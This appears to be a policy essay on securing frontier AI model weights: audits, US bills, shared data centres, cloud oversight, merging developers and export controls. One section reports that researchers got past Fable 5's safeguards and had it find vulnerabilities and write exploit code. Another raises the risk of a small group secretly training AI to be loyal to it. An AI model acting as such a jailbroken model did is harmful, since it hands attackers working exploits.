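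Evaluators already have trouble keeping up with a handful of companies. Some told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). They often share one connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. The evaluation company EquiStamp wanted to build a harder hacking test from unpublished software flaws, but it would be bidding against Russia and North Korea for flaws that can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each.

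Lawrence Chan, formerly of the research group METR, told Axios that people who test models have to stay on good terms with developers, because developers give access voluntarily. Security auditors would face the same basic difficulty, though they would inspect buildings and networks rather than models. A legal right of entry would help them more than extra money.

Auditors may also lack independence from the developers they audit. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, describes evaluators as auditing systems on behalf of the companies that create them, and reports that California lawmakers are still working out how to handle conflicts of interest. If a developer chooses and pays its auditor, it can favour one that asks easy questions. With more developers, a strict auditor would have more potential customers and could better afford to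 lose one, but the market would also support a greater number of lenient auditors. A regulator could avoid the problem by assigning auditors itself and charging developers a standard fee.

Voluntary audits are still better than none, and auditors will learn from them how frontier companies work. Vinh Nguyen, former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, takes a similar view of voluntary commitments in general and calls for enforceable standards and independent oversight to follow them (Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*).

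### The federal bills

Three proposals before Congress in December 2026 would each create a regulator in the Department of Commerce, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main power | Effect of more developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verifiers | Blocking dangerous models, with no binding federal safety standards | Needs more verifiers, who may apply different standards |
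| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | A licence before a model's release | Risks a queue for approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding standards and the power to block release | Needs more government staff for each company |

The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would be the closest equivalent to the NRC's resident inspectors. They would test models before a company used them internally and before release. Resident staff would also get to know a company's habits better than annual visitors could. But Hashim and colleagues describe the evaluators' job as testing models, so the regulator would need to add security specialists to check how well the company protects the weights.

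MONITOR would give the government a simple and powerful sanction, because a company without a licence couldn't release its model. It would do less to prevent theft, because a developer that uses its best model only for its own research might never apply for a licence, yet that model could be the most valuable one to steal. The licensing office would also have to avoid a backlog like FedRAMP's while companies competed to release first.

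The version of FRONTIER introduced in July 2026 set requirements according to the size of the developer, and one of its sponsors said it focused on "the handful of companies" building the most advanced models (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). FRONTIER is the easiest of the three to expand because it relies on outside verifiers. Without binding federal standards, however, fifty developers could each face a different audit, and one verifier's certificate might mean much less than another's.

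Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once. Even if Congress passed the Act in January 2027, most measures wouldn't begin until July 2028. By then, if the central forecast is right, the number of models above 10^26 FLOP should have more than doubled since the end of 2026, so a regulator planned for today's developers could be too small when it opens.

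### Starting with a few, planning for many

Close oversight of today's leading developers is affordable. At $500,000 a year for each inspector, the 25 people in the worked example would cost $12.5 million, which is trivial beside Anthropic and Amazon's $35 billion data centre in Indiana. Mitch and colleagues see the small number of frontier developers as an opportunity for direct engagement and tailored oversight. They are right, and regulators of these developers can't use the health department's excuse that it has a million organisations to check.

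Finding qualified people is the harder constraint. Someone who can judge a defence against a foreign intelligence service could probably earn more building one for a developer. A regulator might be able to hire 25 such experts, but 250 seems unlikely, whatever its budget.

Tailoring everything to five companies is also risky. Inspectors and security teams would settle difficult questions in private, and the resulting rules would suit firms with thousands of staff and their own data centres. A sixth developer would have no clear standard to read before designing its systems. The regulator would have to negotiate a new plan for every newcomer while its best people were already committed elsewhere.

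The regulator could avoid much of this by writing down what its inspectors learn. Once they have seen several good ways to protect weights, it can turn the common parts into specific controls that a less specialised auditor can check. Its scarce experts can then concentrate on new problems and the most dangerous models. An annual fee from each developer would let the staff grow with the industry, although small firms would have to pay less. A register would at least tell the regulator how many developers there are, whereas the GAO found that nobody knew how many biology laboratories existed.

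Waiting for these standards would be a mistake, because regulators will learn what to put in them mostly by inspecting companies. A law could start with close oversight of every covered developer and specify in advance how that oversight would change. For example, a company could move to annual audits once its models offer little beyond what anyone can download.

Automation could let the same staff check still more developers. Cathedral's AI agents needed less than 12 hours to get into Anthropic's business systems, and a regulator could run similar agents against every developer throughout the year. It would have to test the agents regularly against known flaws, because some payment card scanners performed badly. It would also have to protect the results, since a file describing the weaknesses of fifty developers would be worth more to a thief than any one of their models. It could, for example,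 keep the detailed findings on each developer's premises and give its central office only a summary.

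## Can developers share security instead of each building its own?

Much of what an inspector would check costs about the same whatever the company's size. For example, the draft SL5 standard requires two people in the most secure rooms at all times, which takes 336 hours of work a week. If each person works 40 hours a week for 44 weeks a year, the company needs ten people to cover both positions. Ten people are a fifth of the staff at a 50-person start-up and 0.2 per cent at a company of 5,000.

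Other costs, such as watching accounts and monitoring models, grow with the developer's size. Sharing saves little on these, because two developers that pool their monitoring still need roughly as many chips in total as they did separately.

### What sharing saves

Suppose, for illustration, that a secure building, a vetting office and a round-the-clock monitoring team cost $30 million a year, and that all other security takes 5 per cent of a developer's budget. If k developers split the fixed part equally, a developer with an annual budget of B spends this share of it on security:

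5% + $30 million ÷ (k × B)

| Developer's annual budget | Alone | Fixed part shared by five | Fixed part shared by twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 35% | 11% | 6.5% |
| $1 billion | 8% | 5.6% | 5.2% |
| $10 billion | 5.3% | 5.1% | 5.0% |

Sharing security helps the smallest developer a great deal but barely helps the largest. The $10 billion company would save $24 million a year by sharing with four others, but it would have to give rivals some access to its defences. The leading developers therefore have little reason to offer to share. A government, or a company that sells security as a service, is more likely to provide a shared facility.

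Defence contracting shows what happens when small firms have to meet these costs alone. Mitch and colleagues report that many contractors, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, say the rules on classified information and cybersecurity are a significant barrier to entry. After the initial expense, a firm has to keep upgrading its systems, revising its security plan and training its staff, often without a security team. Some firms have given up defence work or never tried to get it. These are the firms' own accounts, and they would prefer lighter rules, but the complaint is believable given how large these costs are for a small firm.

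Critics of strict AI security rules argue that they protect incumbents by keeping smaller rivals out. Mitch and colleagues point to practical help for smaller firms as well as proportionate rules. Where the US government couldn't relax its requirements, it offered small contractors free counselling and compliance training.

Even with advice, a developer still has to pay for a secure building. The Federation of American Scientists' *Shared Classified Commercial Coworking Spaces* proposes a pilot programme of classified offices that small businesses and universities could share. Sharing also answers much of the objection that security rules favour incumbents, because a rule that lets developers rent the required protection is much less of a barrier than one that makes each developer build its own.

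### Who pays and who controls access

Developers could share several kinds of security, and some involve much more trust than others.

| What developers share | Who pays | Who controls access | What each developer must still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cloud provider's hardened data centre | Customers, through the price of computing | The provider controls the building and machines, and the developer controls its own accounts | Manage log-ins, train staff and secure its own code |
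| A government-owned data centre | Mainly taxpayers | The government decides who may enter | Protect every copy and every secret kept elsewhere |
| Government break-in tests | Taxpayers | The developer agrees the scope | Fix what the testers find |
| Common standards and components | Standards bodies and volunteers for standards, buyers for components | Each developer, since nobody else needs to reach its weights | Install and run them properly |
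| Staff vetting | The government, the developer or both | The government checks people, and the developer usually decides what they may reach | Watch for insider threats after hiring |
| Threat warnings | Members and government | Each member decides what to disclose | Act on the warnings |

Every arrangement leaves some security work to the developer, as the last column shows. The Frontier Model Forum's list of basic practices includes giving staff the least access they need, requiring two administrators for critical actions, logging unusual behaviour and rehearsing the response to a break-in. A company that hosts a developer's systems can't do most of this for it, because the work depends on knowing which staff work on what.

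### Training in a provider's data centre

Many developers already share some security by renting computers from cloud companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes how these companies and their customers usually divide the work. The provider guards the building, updates firmware, destroys old equipment, runs the firewalls and keeps customers' systems apart. It spreads the cost over all its customers, so a small developer gets physical protection it could not afford alone. The customer manages its own staff, data and access rules.

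A careless customer can undo all of this, since a thief with a stolen log-in doesn't need to get past the guards. Even if the customer is careful, Heim and colleagues thought that providers' normal measures were likely to stop opportunistic attackers but not well-resourced, persistent experts. That is roughly SL2 in RAND's terms. A developer that needs SL4 would therefore have to rent a cloud much more secure than an ordinary one.

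Cloud companies are starting to offer something closer to shared security. The Next Web (2026) reported in July on a classified AI cloud from CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, and Leidos, a defence contractor. Classified work needs a cleared building, cleared staff and no connection to the public internet. The service is for government work, so it doesn't yet help a start-up protect a training run, but it suggests that private companies can sell this kind of isolation.

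RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes another possible shared facility, which would run finished models for users. It would strictly partition its systems and use links that physically allow data to flow in only one direction. RAND's researchers think builders could start now with proven technology. The facility's drawbacks are limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so the researchers recommend it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

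Researchers who change their code every day couldn't easily work under those conditions, but a model needs protection while it is still in training. A small developer could move a finished model into such a facility, but it would still need separate defences for the copies and code on its research network.

### Cloud companies as a checkpoint

Heim and colleagues proposed four roles for cloud companies: securing AI systems, keeping records of large customers, verifying what those customers do, and cutting off those that break the rules. Banks already do similar work when they check customers' identities and report suspicious payments.

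A provider can do some of this without reading a customer's code or data. Its billing records show how many chips a customer used and for how long, and network traffic and power use can help distinguish training a model from running one. The provider can then estimate training compute by multiplying the chips' combined speed by the time and by how heavily the customer used them. A run of 10^26 FLOP occupies tens of thousands of advanced chips for months, so a provider would almost certainly notice it.

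This would help with two problems caused by a growing number of developers. Regulators would learn about a newcomer when it rented the chips, even if it had no revenue and published nothing about its training. And a provider could ask for proof of adequate security before a large run began, which is when the duty to protect the model should start. Heim and colleagues suggest such checks mainly for government notification and approvals, but a provider could check a security certificate in the same way.

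A provider can see only some of what its customers do. It can't tell which data a customer used or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, unless the customer gives it access or uses special hardware to prove it. A developer might also split a run among several providers to stay below a threshold, so providers would have to compare records to catch this. And a small company that trains a downloaded model to hack at an expert level may use too little computing power for a provider to notice.

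Five companies hold most of the world's AI computing power, so a regulator could supervise most of it through them even if there were fifty developers. But three of the five also develop AI models. Google and Meta train frontier models, and Amazon makes the open-weight model Ergo.

A company that develops AI on its own chips has little reason to report its own violations. Heim and colleagues saw the same problem where a compute provider and a developer are close partners, because both profit from rapid progress. They suggested extra outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme and possibly licences for providers. They also wanted the rules to cover a company's internal use of its own chips, since otherwise the largest developers could avoid them altogether.

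A provider could also be too strict with its rivals. If developers could train only in certified data centres, and their competitors owned most of those, an incumbent could delay a newcomer by questioning its paperwork. Heim and colleagues expected little effect on competition, because the rules would apply only to customers whose workloads cost tens of millions of dollars or more. That threshold would exempt ordinary start-ups, but the rules would still cover a new frontier developer. Regulators should therefore require certified providers to serve every qualified developer on equal terms.

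US policy briefly moved in this direction. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report very large computing clusters. It also told the Department of Commerce to make cloud companies report foreign customers that trained very large models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the proposed rule on foreign customers had taken effect. The state and European laws on model weights put the duty on the developer, so the cloud provider's responsibilities depend largely on contracts.

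Security guidance for AI data centres is still at an early stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has drafted an analysis of the main threats to these centres, and this analysis will inform later security guidelines, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*. Once the guidelines are finished, providers could certify against them.

Any national scheme would also have to deal with customers who move abroad. Heim and colleagues warned that strict rules in one country could push risky projects to places with less oversight, and they suggested making access to advanced chips conditional on joining a common scheme. That would work only while the countries in the scheme controlled the supply of the best chips.

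### Testing and vetting by government

Governments have some abilities that a developer can't easily buy. Some of the US government's red teams, which imitate real attackers, use classified intelligence about how foreign states operate. These teams can also run longer tests. A commercial test typically lasts two or three months, but Mitch and colleagues describe one by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) that lasted eight. Agencies already offer such tests free to defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure, and could extend them to AI developers.

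This help would be hard to scale. If each test occupies a team for eight months, testing five developers a year would take between three and four teams, and testing fifty would take more than thirty. Government red teams already have trouble keeping staff, and CISA's red team lost people in early 2025. The longest tests should therefore go to the few developers whose models would do the most harm, and the rest should get shorter or automated tests.

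Developers may also be reluctant to let government hackers into their networks, because the hackers would see trade secrets and might report weaknesses to regulators. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with joint exercises in which the company's defenders watch the attack as it happens. These exercises are less realistic tests, but the defenders learn more from them and both sides can build trust.

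Background checks are another job that the state can do better. A private employer can ask for references, but it can't search intelligence files for links to a foreign spy agency. Mitch and colleagues describe three ways for the government to help:

- It could give key AI staff full security clearances and keep monitoring them, though this would exclude people who aren't US citizens.
- It could investigate selected people without granting a clearance and leave the hiring decision to the company, which could include foreign nationals but would need new legal authority.
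- It could check names against security databases and return a simple pass or fail.

The third method is the cheapest and the easiest to extend to many firms. A similar programme for chemical plants found at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism who had sought access. But innocent people can lose their jobs because of mistakes in the databases, and database checks reveal little about whether an employee is careless or short of money. Full clearances are also slow, and the agency responsible already had a substantial backlog in 2025.

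### Standards, components and warnings

A written standard is the easiest form of security to share, because the same document can serve fifty developers as well as five. AI developers still lack standards for some of the controls they most need. Mitch and colleagues compared the 126 measures in RAND's security levels SL2 to SL4 with five existing sets of security guidance. They found no detailed standard for several measures, including monitoring how people and programs interact with model weights, and regularly testing security by trying to steal one's own weights.

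Some of that work is under way. The agenda for NIST's July 2026 workshop included talks on the SL5 Task Force's draft and on a RAND standard for SL3 (NIST, 2026). The SL3 standard may be more useful to newcomers, because most of them will need SL3 long before they can consider SL5. NIST usually works slowly and by consensus, so it has tried publishing very early drafts to save time. Because methods are changing so fast, a new developer would probably benefit more from a rough standard now than from a polished one in three years.

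Shared components could save each developer from designing the same defences. Candidates include tamper-resistant devices that hold the weights while a model runs, and confidential computing, in which the chip keeps data secret even from the machine's owner. As of 2025, nobody had used confidential computing at the scale of frontier training, and Mitch and colleagues suggested that government and industry jointly fund large trials. A small developer couldn't persuade a chip maker to add these features, but it could buy them once larger customers had persuaded one to do so.

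Sharing warnings about attacks costs much less than sharing a building. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and high-risk capabilities. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre, a body through which firms in one industry warn each other.

Mitch and colleagues give an example of how an exchange with government could work. An intelligence agency learns of a campaign to trick AI companies' staff into revealing passwords. It writes an unclassified summary, which a lead agency sends to all the developers. Their security teams look for signs of the attack and report back, even if they find nothing. The lead agency removes the companies' names, returns the findings to the intelligence agency, and sends more detail to the developers that were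 attacked.

Such an exchange becomes more useful as the number of developers grows, since the rest can learn from an attack on any one of them, but it also becomes harder to run. A company may admit a break-in to four firms it knows well, but not to forty-nine that include its newest rivals. A small security team can also receive more alerts than it can read. In a 2019 survey, only 17 per cent of security staff who used threat intelligence named industry sharing centres as their main source.

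An exchange limited to members of an industry group would miss the firms most likely to need it, because the least protected developer will often be a new one that hasn't joined. Serious warnings should therefore go to every known frontier developer, including those that contribute nothing in return. Some warnings will remain classified, and a small firm may have no cleared staff and no secure room to read them in. Shared classified offices would provide the secure room and cost far less than a data centre.

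### Nevo's plan for SL5

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on model weights, proposed the largest plan for sharing security, a national sprint, in an essay for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. Nevo argues that the United States would be years away from being able to stop a hostile state even if national security depended on doing so tomorrow, and doesn't expect competing companies to close the gap alone.

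The plan would run for two to three years under the White House and develop the tools for SL5 without requiring anyone to use them immediately, which Nevo calls optionality. Government agencies would share anti-tamper technology that they have so far kept to themselves, develop ways to prove mathematically that important software is free of certain flaws, and map where AI hardware comes from. They would also test strategically important AI systems every quarter by attacking them with unpublished software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' log-ins.

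For the data centres, Nevo proposes three steps:

1. Government agencies study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible, including whether they could convert an existing site.
2. The Department of Defense or the Department of Energy supports small pilot sites that run models but don't train them.
3. If the pilots succeed, government and industry build full-scale sites for tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and public-private partnerships would operate them, much like the national laboratories.

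The pilot sites could also house a model that was found to be dangerous only after training. This could be especially valuable as the number of developers grows, because no government could give fifty companies an SL5 building each. One or two emergency sites could instead serve any company that unexpectedly trained a model needing that level of security. The developer would still have to delete or protect its other copies of the model, and the site would have to be ready in advance.

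So far, the published follow-up consists mostly of designs, drafts and budget requests. It includes RAND's inference design, NIST's draft on data centres and the SL5 Task Force's mock facilities. The Pentagon's latest budget proposal includes AI data centres and supercomputers, but an official told DefenseScoop that they were meant to support AI use across the federal government. None of this amounts to the government-owned SL5 sites that Nevo described. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) were still urging Washington in late November to treat these companies' security as a national responsibility.

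Nevo's case for public money is strong at SL5, where the defence is against foreign states and no company would recover its costs. It is weaker at SL2 and SL3, because developers already have commercial reasons to keep criminals out. Subsidising rich companies at those levels would mostly save their shareholders money, so any subsidy should go to small developers with dangerous models.

### When one building holds many models

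The main objection to sharing security is that one failure could expose every participating developer. A data centre holding twenty developers' models would be among the most attractive targets in the world, and a single corrupt administrator might reach all the models.

Whether the move is still worthwhile depends on how insecure the developers were before. Suppose a weakly protected developer has a 10 per cent chance of losing a model each year, and moving into a shared data centre halves that risk by replacing its poor buildings and networks. The table uses the earlier arithmetic for shared suppliers to show how high the yearly chance of a failure that exposes every tenant could be before the move stopped reducing total harm.

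| Developers sharing | If the first theft does all the harm | If every stolen model does equal harm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 24% | 5.3% |
| 20 | 66% | 5.3% |

The middle column applies when the models are similar and the thief posts the first one online. Twenty weak developers working separately would together face an 88 per cent chance of at least one theft a year, so even a fairly insecure shared data centre would be an improvement. The last column applies when each model adds a new danger or goes to a different thief. The shared data centre then has to be much safer, however many developers use it.

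A well-protected developer has less to gain from sharing. If its risk is 2 per cent and moving would halve it, the shared data centre's chance of failure must be below about 1 per cent for the move to help, assuming every stolen model does equal harm. Leading developers would often be right to stay out. Sharing is most likely to lower total risk when the developers are small, with similar models and poor defences, and the provider is much better at security than they are.

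Adding tenants can eventually make things worse, because a fuller building attracts more determined attackers. Most of the saving in the cost example comes from the first few tenants, so four buildings with five tenants each would keep most of it, and a failure at one would expose five models instead of twenty.

Outages are a separate worry. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) warns that disruption at data centres could spread to other critical systems as government and industry come to depend on AI. A training run can usually wait for repairs, but a hospital or an army that relies on a model may not be able to. Using several sites would also help with outages, provided the sites could take over one another's work.

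Separate buildings protect against a shared failure only if they don't depend on the same software or administrators. If all four ran the same access software, one flaw could open them all, and an administrator with rights at every site would be as dangerous as if the developers shared a single building. Each site would need its own administrators. Each developer should also hold its own encryption keys, so that a thief who got past the provider's defences would still have to break into each developer separately.

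## Would fewer developers be safer, and could their number be limited?

Twenty developers sharing a guarded building would still each have their own staff, accounts and secrets. A government that thought twenty was too many could merge the leading developers or stop new ones from starting. At the extreme, it could allow only one project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work as well as a skilled person. Hadshar and Davidson examined that option in the Forethought note on merging the West's leading projects, and they describe the note as rough and tentative.

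### The security case for one project

A single project gives thieves fewer systems to attack than several developers do, but if it is large enough, more people could leak information. A government would probably merge developers to move faster, and would then hire more staff. If three developers with 100 staff each became one project with 1,000, the number of networks would fall from three to one, while the number of people who could leak something would rise from 300 to 1,000.

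A single project could also spend more on its defences than any of several smaller ones. It would work closely with the government, so it could use security that private companies can't buy. Hadshar and Davidson accept this but point out that the government could provide or require strong security at several projects, and that research could make such security cheaper for all of them. The greater resources of a single project are therefore as much a reason for government help as for a merger.

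A merger might provoke earlier and more serious attacks, and these could come before the project had finished building its defences. A model stolen early would be weaker, which would limit the damage, but an intruder who got in early might still have access when the models were stronger.

Merging developers into a single project can reduce the risk of theft even if the project attracts more determined thieves. If five developers each have an independent 5 per cent risk of theft a year, the chance that at least one is robbed is 23 per cent, so a single project is safer unless its risk is higher than that. If pooling their chips and staff produced a model that could do twice as much harm, the break-even point would fall to about 11 per cent. Nobody can estimate these numbers well enough to say whether a real project would be above or below it.

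Hadshar and Davidson conclude that the net effect of a merger on theft is unclear. They think a merger is more likely to keep models away from less capable thieves than from China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended project and would have a stronger motive to do so. This weakens the security case for merging, because SL3 is meant to stop those less capable thieves, and developers can reach SL3 without merging.

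Critics reply that a thief needs to breach only the least secure of several projects. Hadshar answers that the US government could secure two to five projects to a high level. In the note, Hadshar and Davidson were more cautious, saying that they saw no reason in principle why the government couldn't protect several projects, but that they weren't experts.

The answer works for a small number of projects. Five projects with a yearly risk of 1 per cent each have a combined yearly risk of 4.9 per cent, about the same as one project with a 5 per cent risk. Twenty projects at 1 per cent have a combined risk of 18 per cent, and the government would struggle to find enough testers and vetting staff to get every project down to 1 per cent.

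### Concentrated power

Hadshar and Davidson object to a merger mainly because it could help a small group seize power, a concern that has little to do with theft. They worry that the group could keep the strongest AI for itself or secretly train it to be loyal to them. A single project would have no Western competitor, so it would have less reason to sell its best models, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing. It would probably also be closer to the government, since a president can work more closely with one project than with five.

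A government could write safeguards into the merged project's rules, such as a ban on political lobbying or a duty to let many companies adapt and sell its models. But a monopoly follows such rules only while somebody enforces them, whereas a company with competitors has to sell good products or lose customers. Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, but they say they could easily be wrong, for example if strong enough security turned out to be possible at one project but not at several.

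The guess that several projects would be better than one seems right for now. With government help, several projects could get much of the security benefit of having only one, but it is hard to see what would replace competition as a check on a single project.

Some remedies for concentrated power would make theft easier. Forethought suggests that a dominant project might have to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Every buyer would then hold weights worth stealing. Forethought also suggests requiring cheap online access to models nearly as good as the best. That would share the benefits without spreading copies of the weights, although others could still distill the models.

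### Racing, and how security affects it

With only one Western project, Western companies would no longer neglect safety to beat each other. Hadshar and Davidson think this benefit may be smaller than it looks, because regulation can also restrain companies and because competitors sometimes push each other to be safer. The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooling Western chips might give the United States a lead long enough to slow down at a dangerous moment, or it might prompt China to merge its own projects and speed up.

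Better security could also intensify a race between states, whether or not developers merge. If a rival can steal each new model within weeks, building it first gives a state little advantage. Strong security makes the lead last longer, so states have more to gain from winning and more to lose from falling behind.

Hadshar and Davidson think better security would probably reduce racing. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead of China, but China can steal each new model within a month. The effective lead is then one month, which leaves almost no time for careful testing. With good security, the lead is the full nine months.

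Both effects could occur together, with the leader able to slow down while the follower speeds up. This is a poor argument for weaker security, because criminals may also be able to steal a model that a rival state can steal easily. It is a better argument for giving the follower some assurance that it won't lose everything by being second.

### Ways to limit the number

Rising costs may limit the number of frontier developers without any government action. Forethought makes the point with two projects: a second can pay for itself if total revenue is more than double the cost of training. If n equal developers share revenue R and each pays a cost C, the same reasoning gives:

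n ≤ R ÷ C

If AGI generated $1 trillion in revenue and each developer had to spend $200 billion, up to five could cover their costs. Higher training costs would reduce that number and higher revenue would increase it, so market forces may not keep it small.

Governments have several ways to hold it down.

| Method | What it can limit | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Licences to train | Large training runs within one country | Foreign developers, and companies that modify downloaded models cheaply |
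| Chip controls | How much computing developers in other countries can buy | Better algorithms, and thieves who only want to run a model |
| Export controls on models | Transfers of technology abroad | New developers at home, and anything already public |
| Agreements between states | Developers in every member state | States that stay out or cheat |

A licence limits the number of developers only if the government refuses some qualified applicants. Otherwise it is a security standard that developers must meet before they start, and their number depends on how many can meet it. Hadshar and Davidson briefly mention a body that would have to approve the training of significantly more capable AI. Requiring approval before training would be better for security than requiring a licence before release, as the MONITOR Act does, because a thief can steal a model that its developer never releases.

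A fixed quota of developer licences would be hard to allocate fairly. An auction would favour the richest companies, and giving licences to existing developers would protect them from competition. The best reason for a quota is that regulators have too few inspectors. If close oversight takes five inspectors per developer and the regulator can train ten a year, it could issue two new licences a year. The limit would grow with the regulator's capacity, and a newcomer could estimate when it would get a licence. A developer that lost its licence would still have its old model weights, so its duty to protect or delete them would have to continue.

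Chip controls can affect developers in other countries. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) says US limits on chip sales to China have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, though Chinese companies have found workarounds. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have gone further by capping chip exports country by country and adding model weights to the list of controlled goods. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025 because it thought the rule had "stifled American innovation", according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*.

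Limiting a country's chips only delays it in reaching any particular capability. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a country with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match today's best model in about two years. By then the leader would probably have a better model. Chip controls are therefore more useful for limiting how many developers are at the frontier than how many can eventually build a model with a given dangerous ability.

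### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The United States used export controls in a new way on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, for selected security organisations. Ten days before the Commerce Department's order, President Trump had signed an order creating a voluntary scheme in which developers could let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before they released them to trusted partners.

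The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that day. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

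The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had got past some of Fable's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called this a narrow problem and warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the concerns.

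The Commerce Department eased the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos to "certain trusted partners", as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called them in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). They included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

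In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls. OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, without a formal order.

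The episode showed that the US government can take a model off the market within hours. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Lawfare explained that such a letter takes effect immediately and needs no public consultation. Speed is valuable if a model is dangerous, but this process gave Anthropic little chance to dispute the evidence first. Anthropic had older models to sell while it waited, whereas a start-up with one product might have lost all its revenue.

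The order did little about theft or the number of developers. It restricted who could use the models but didn't stop any company from training another. The disputed abilities also weren't unique to Anthropic's models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model Anthropic tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but it also reported that government researchers considered Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong.

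The legal basis was also weak. US law treats the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review argues that applying this to a chatbot is a considerable stretch, because users see the model's answers but never its weights, design or code. The government might have argued that users could distil the model from its answers, but existing rules don't treat the mere possibility of reconstructing a technology as a release.

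Giving someone a model's weights probably would count as an export, so export law is better suited to controlling copies of a model than conversations with it. A rule on weights would still burden developers, because many of their technical staff are foreign nationals, and each might need a licence before working directly with the weights.

### China's draft controls

China took almost the opposite approach on 16 October 2026, when its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers transferring restricted technology abroad and installing it on foreign servers, but not foreigners' use of a Chinese model through a website, app or programming interface.

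*China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that China would prohibit the export of core technology from large models trained on key sensitive national data, and from agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or central government work. It would restrict other technologies, which companies could still export if they followed the rules. Technology that is already public, for example through open-source release or academic papers, would be exempt.

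The ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, including by systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. The controls also let Beijing influence which Chinese technology foreign rivals can obtain. Public consultation closed on 15 November, and companies must register certain transfers until the final rules take effect.

The draft would probably do little to reduce the number of Chinese developers. It controls exports, so a new company in Shanghai could still train a model for Chinese customers. It also doesn't set a required level of protection against theft, although a country that classifies a model as too sensitive to export has good reason to set one.

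The controls could still affect how long American companies have to guard their models. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the closed frontier by about half as long as the best American open-weight model does. If the Chinese government stopped its developers from releasing the weights of their best models, a stolen American model could stay ahead of anything freely available for nearly twice as long.

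That seems unlikely under the current draft, which promises simplified licensing for open-source exports. *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reported that DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, have since completed the registration they needed to release models openly and license them abroad. In July, however, Chinese officials talked to companies including Alibaba and ByteDance about restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to AsiaOne.

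### What shared minimum standards would need

An American licence does not bind a company that trains in Shenzhen or Abu Dhabi on its own chips. If five American developers eliminated their risk of theft while ten foreign ones each kept a 5 per cent yearly risk, the chance of at least one theft that year would still be about 40 per cent. The foreign models might be less capable, which would reduce the harm, but several Chinese developers are only months behind.

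Strict national controls can even increase the number of developers. According to Sobhan, after the June order some European lawmakers called the US government's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and said it strengthened the case for European AI sovereignty. A country that can't rely on buying access to the best models has a reason to fund its own developer, which would then have model weights to protect.

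States could instead agree on a minimum level of security for every frontier developer. For this to work, they would have to settle several things:

- They would need common tests for deciding which models are dangerous enough to count, because any fixed compute threshold would soon be out of date.
- The standard would have to specify which attackers a developer must stop. A promise of "adequate" security would let each government decide for itself.
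- Each state would need evidence that the others were complying, without learning how to break into their developers' systems.
- Governments would have to report thefts quickly, including embarrassing ones.
- The agreement would need a rule on open release, or a developer could guard a dangerous model perfectly until the day it published the weights.
- Members would need a reason to join and a penalty for cheating, and access to advanced chips could serve as both.

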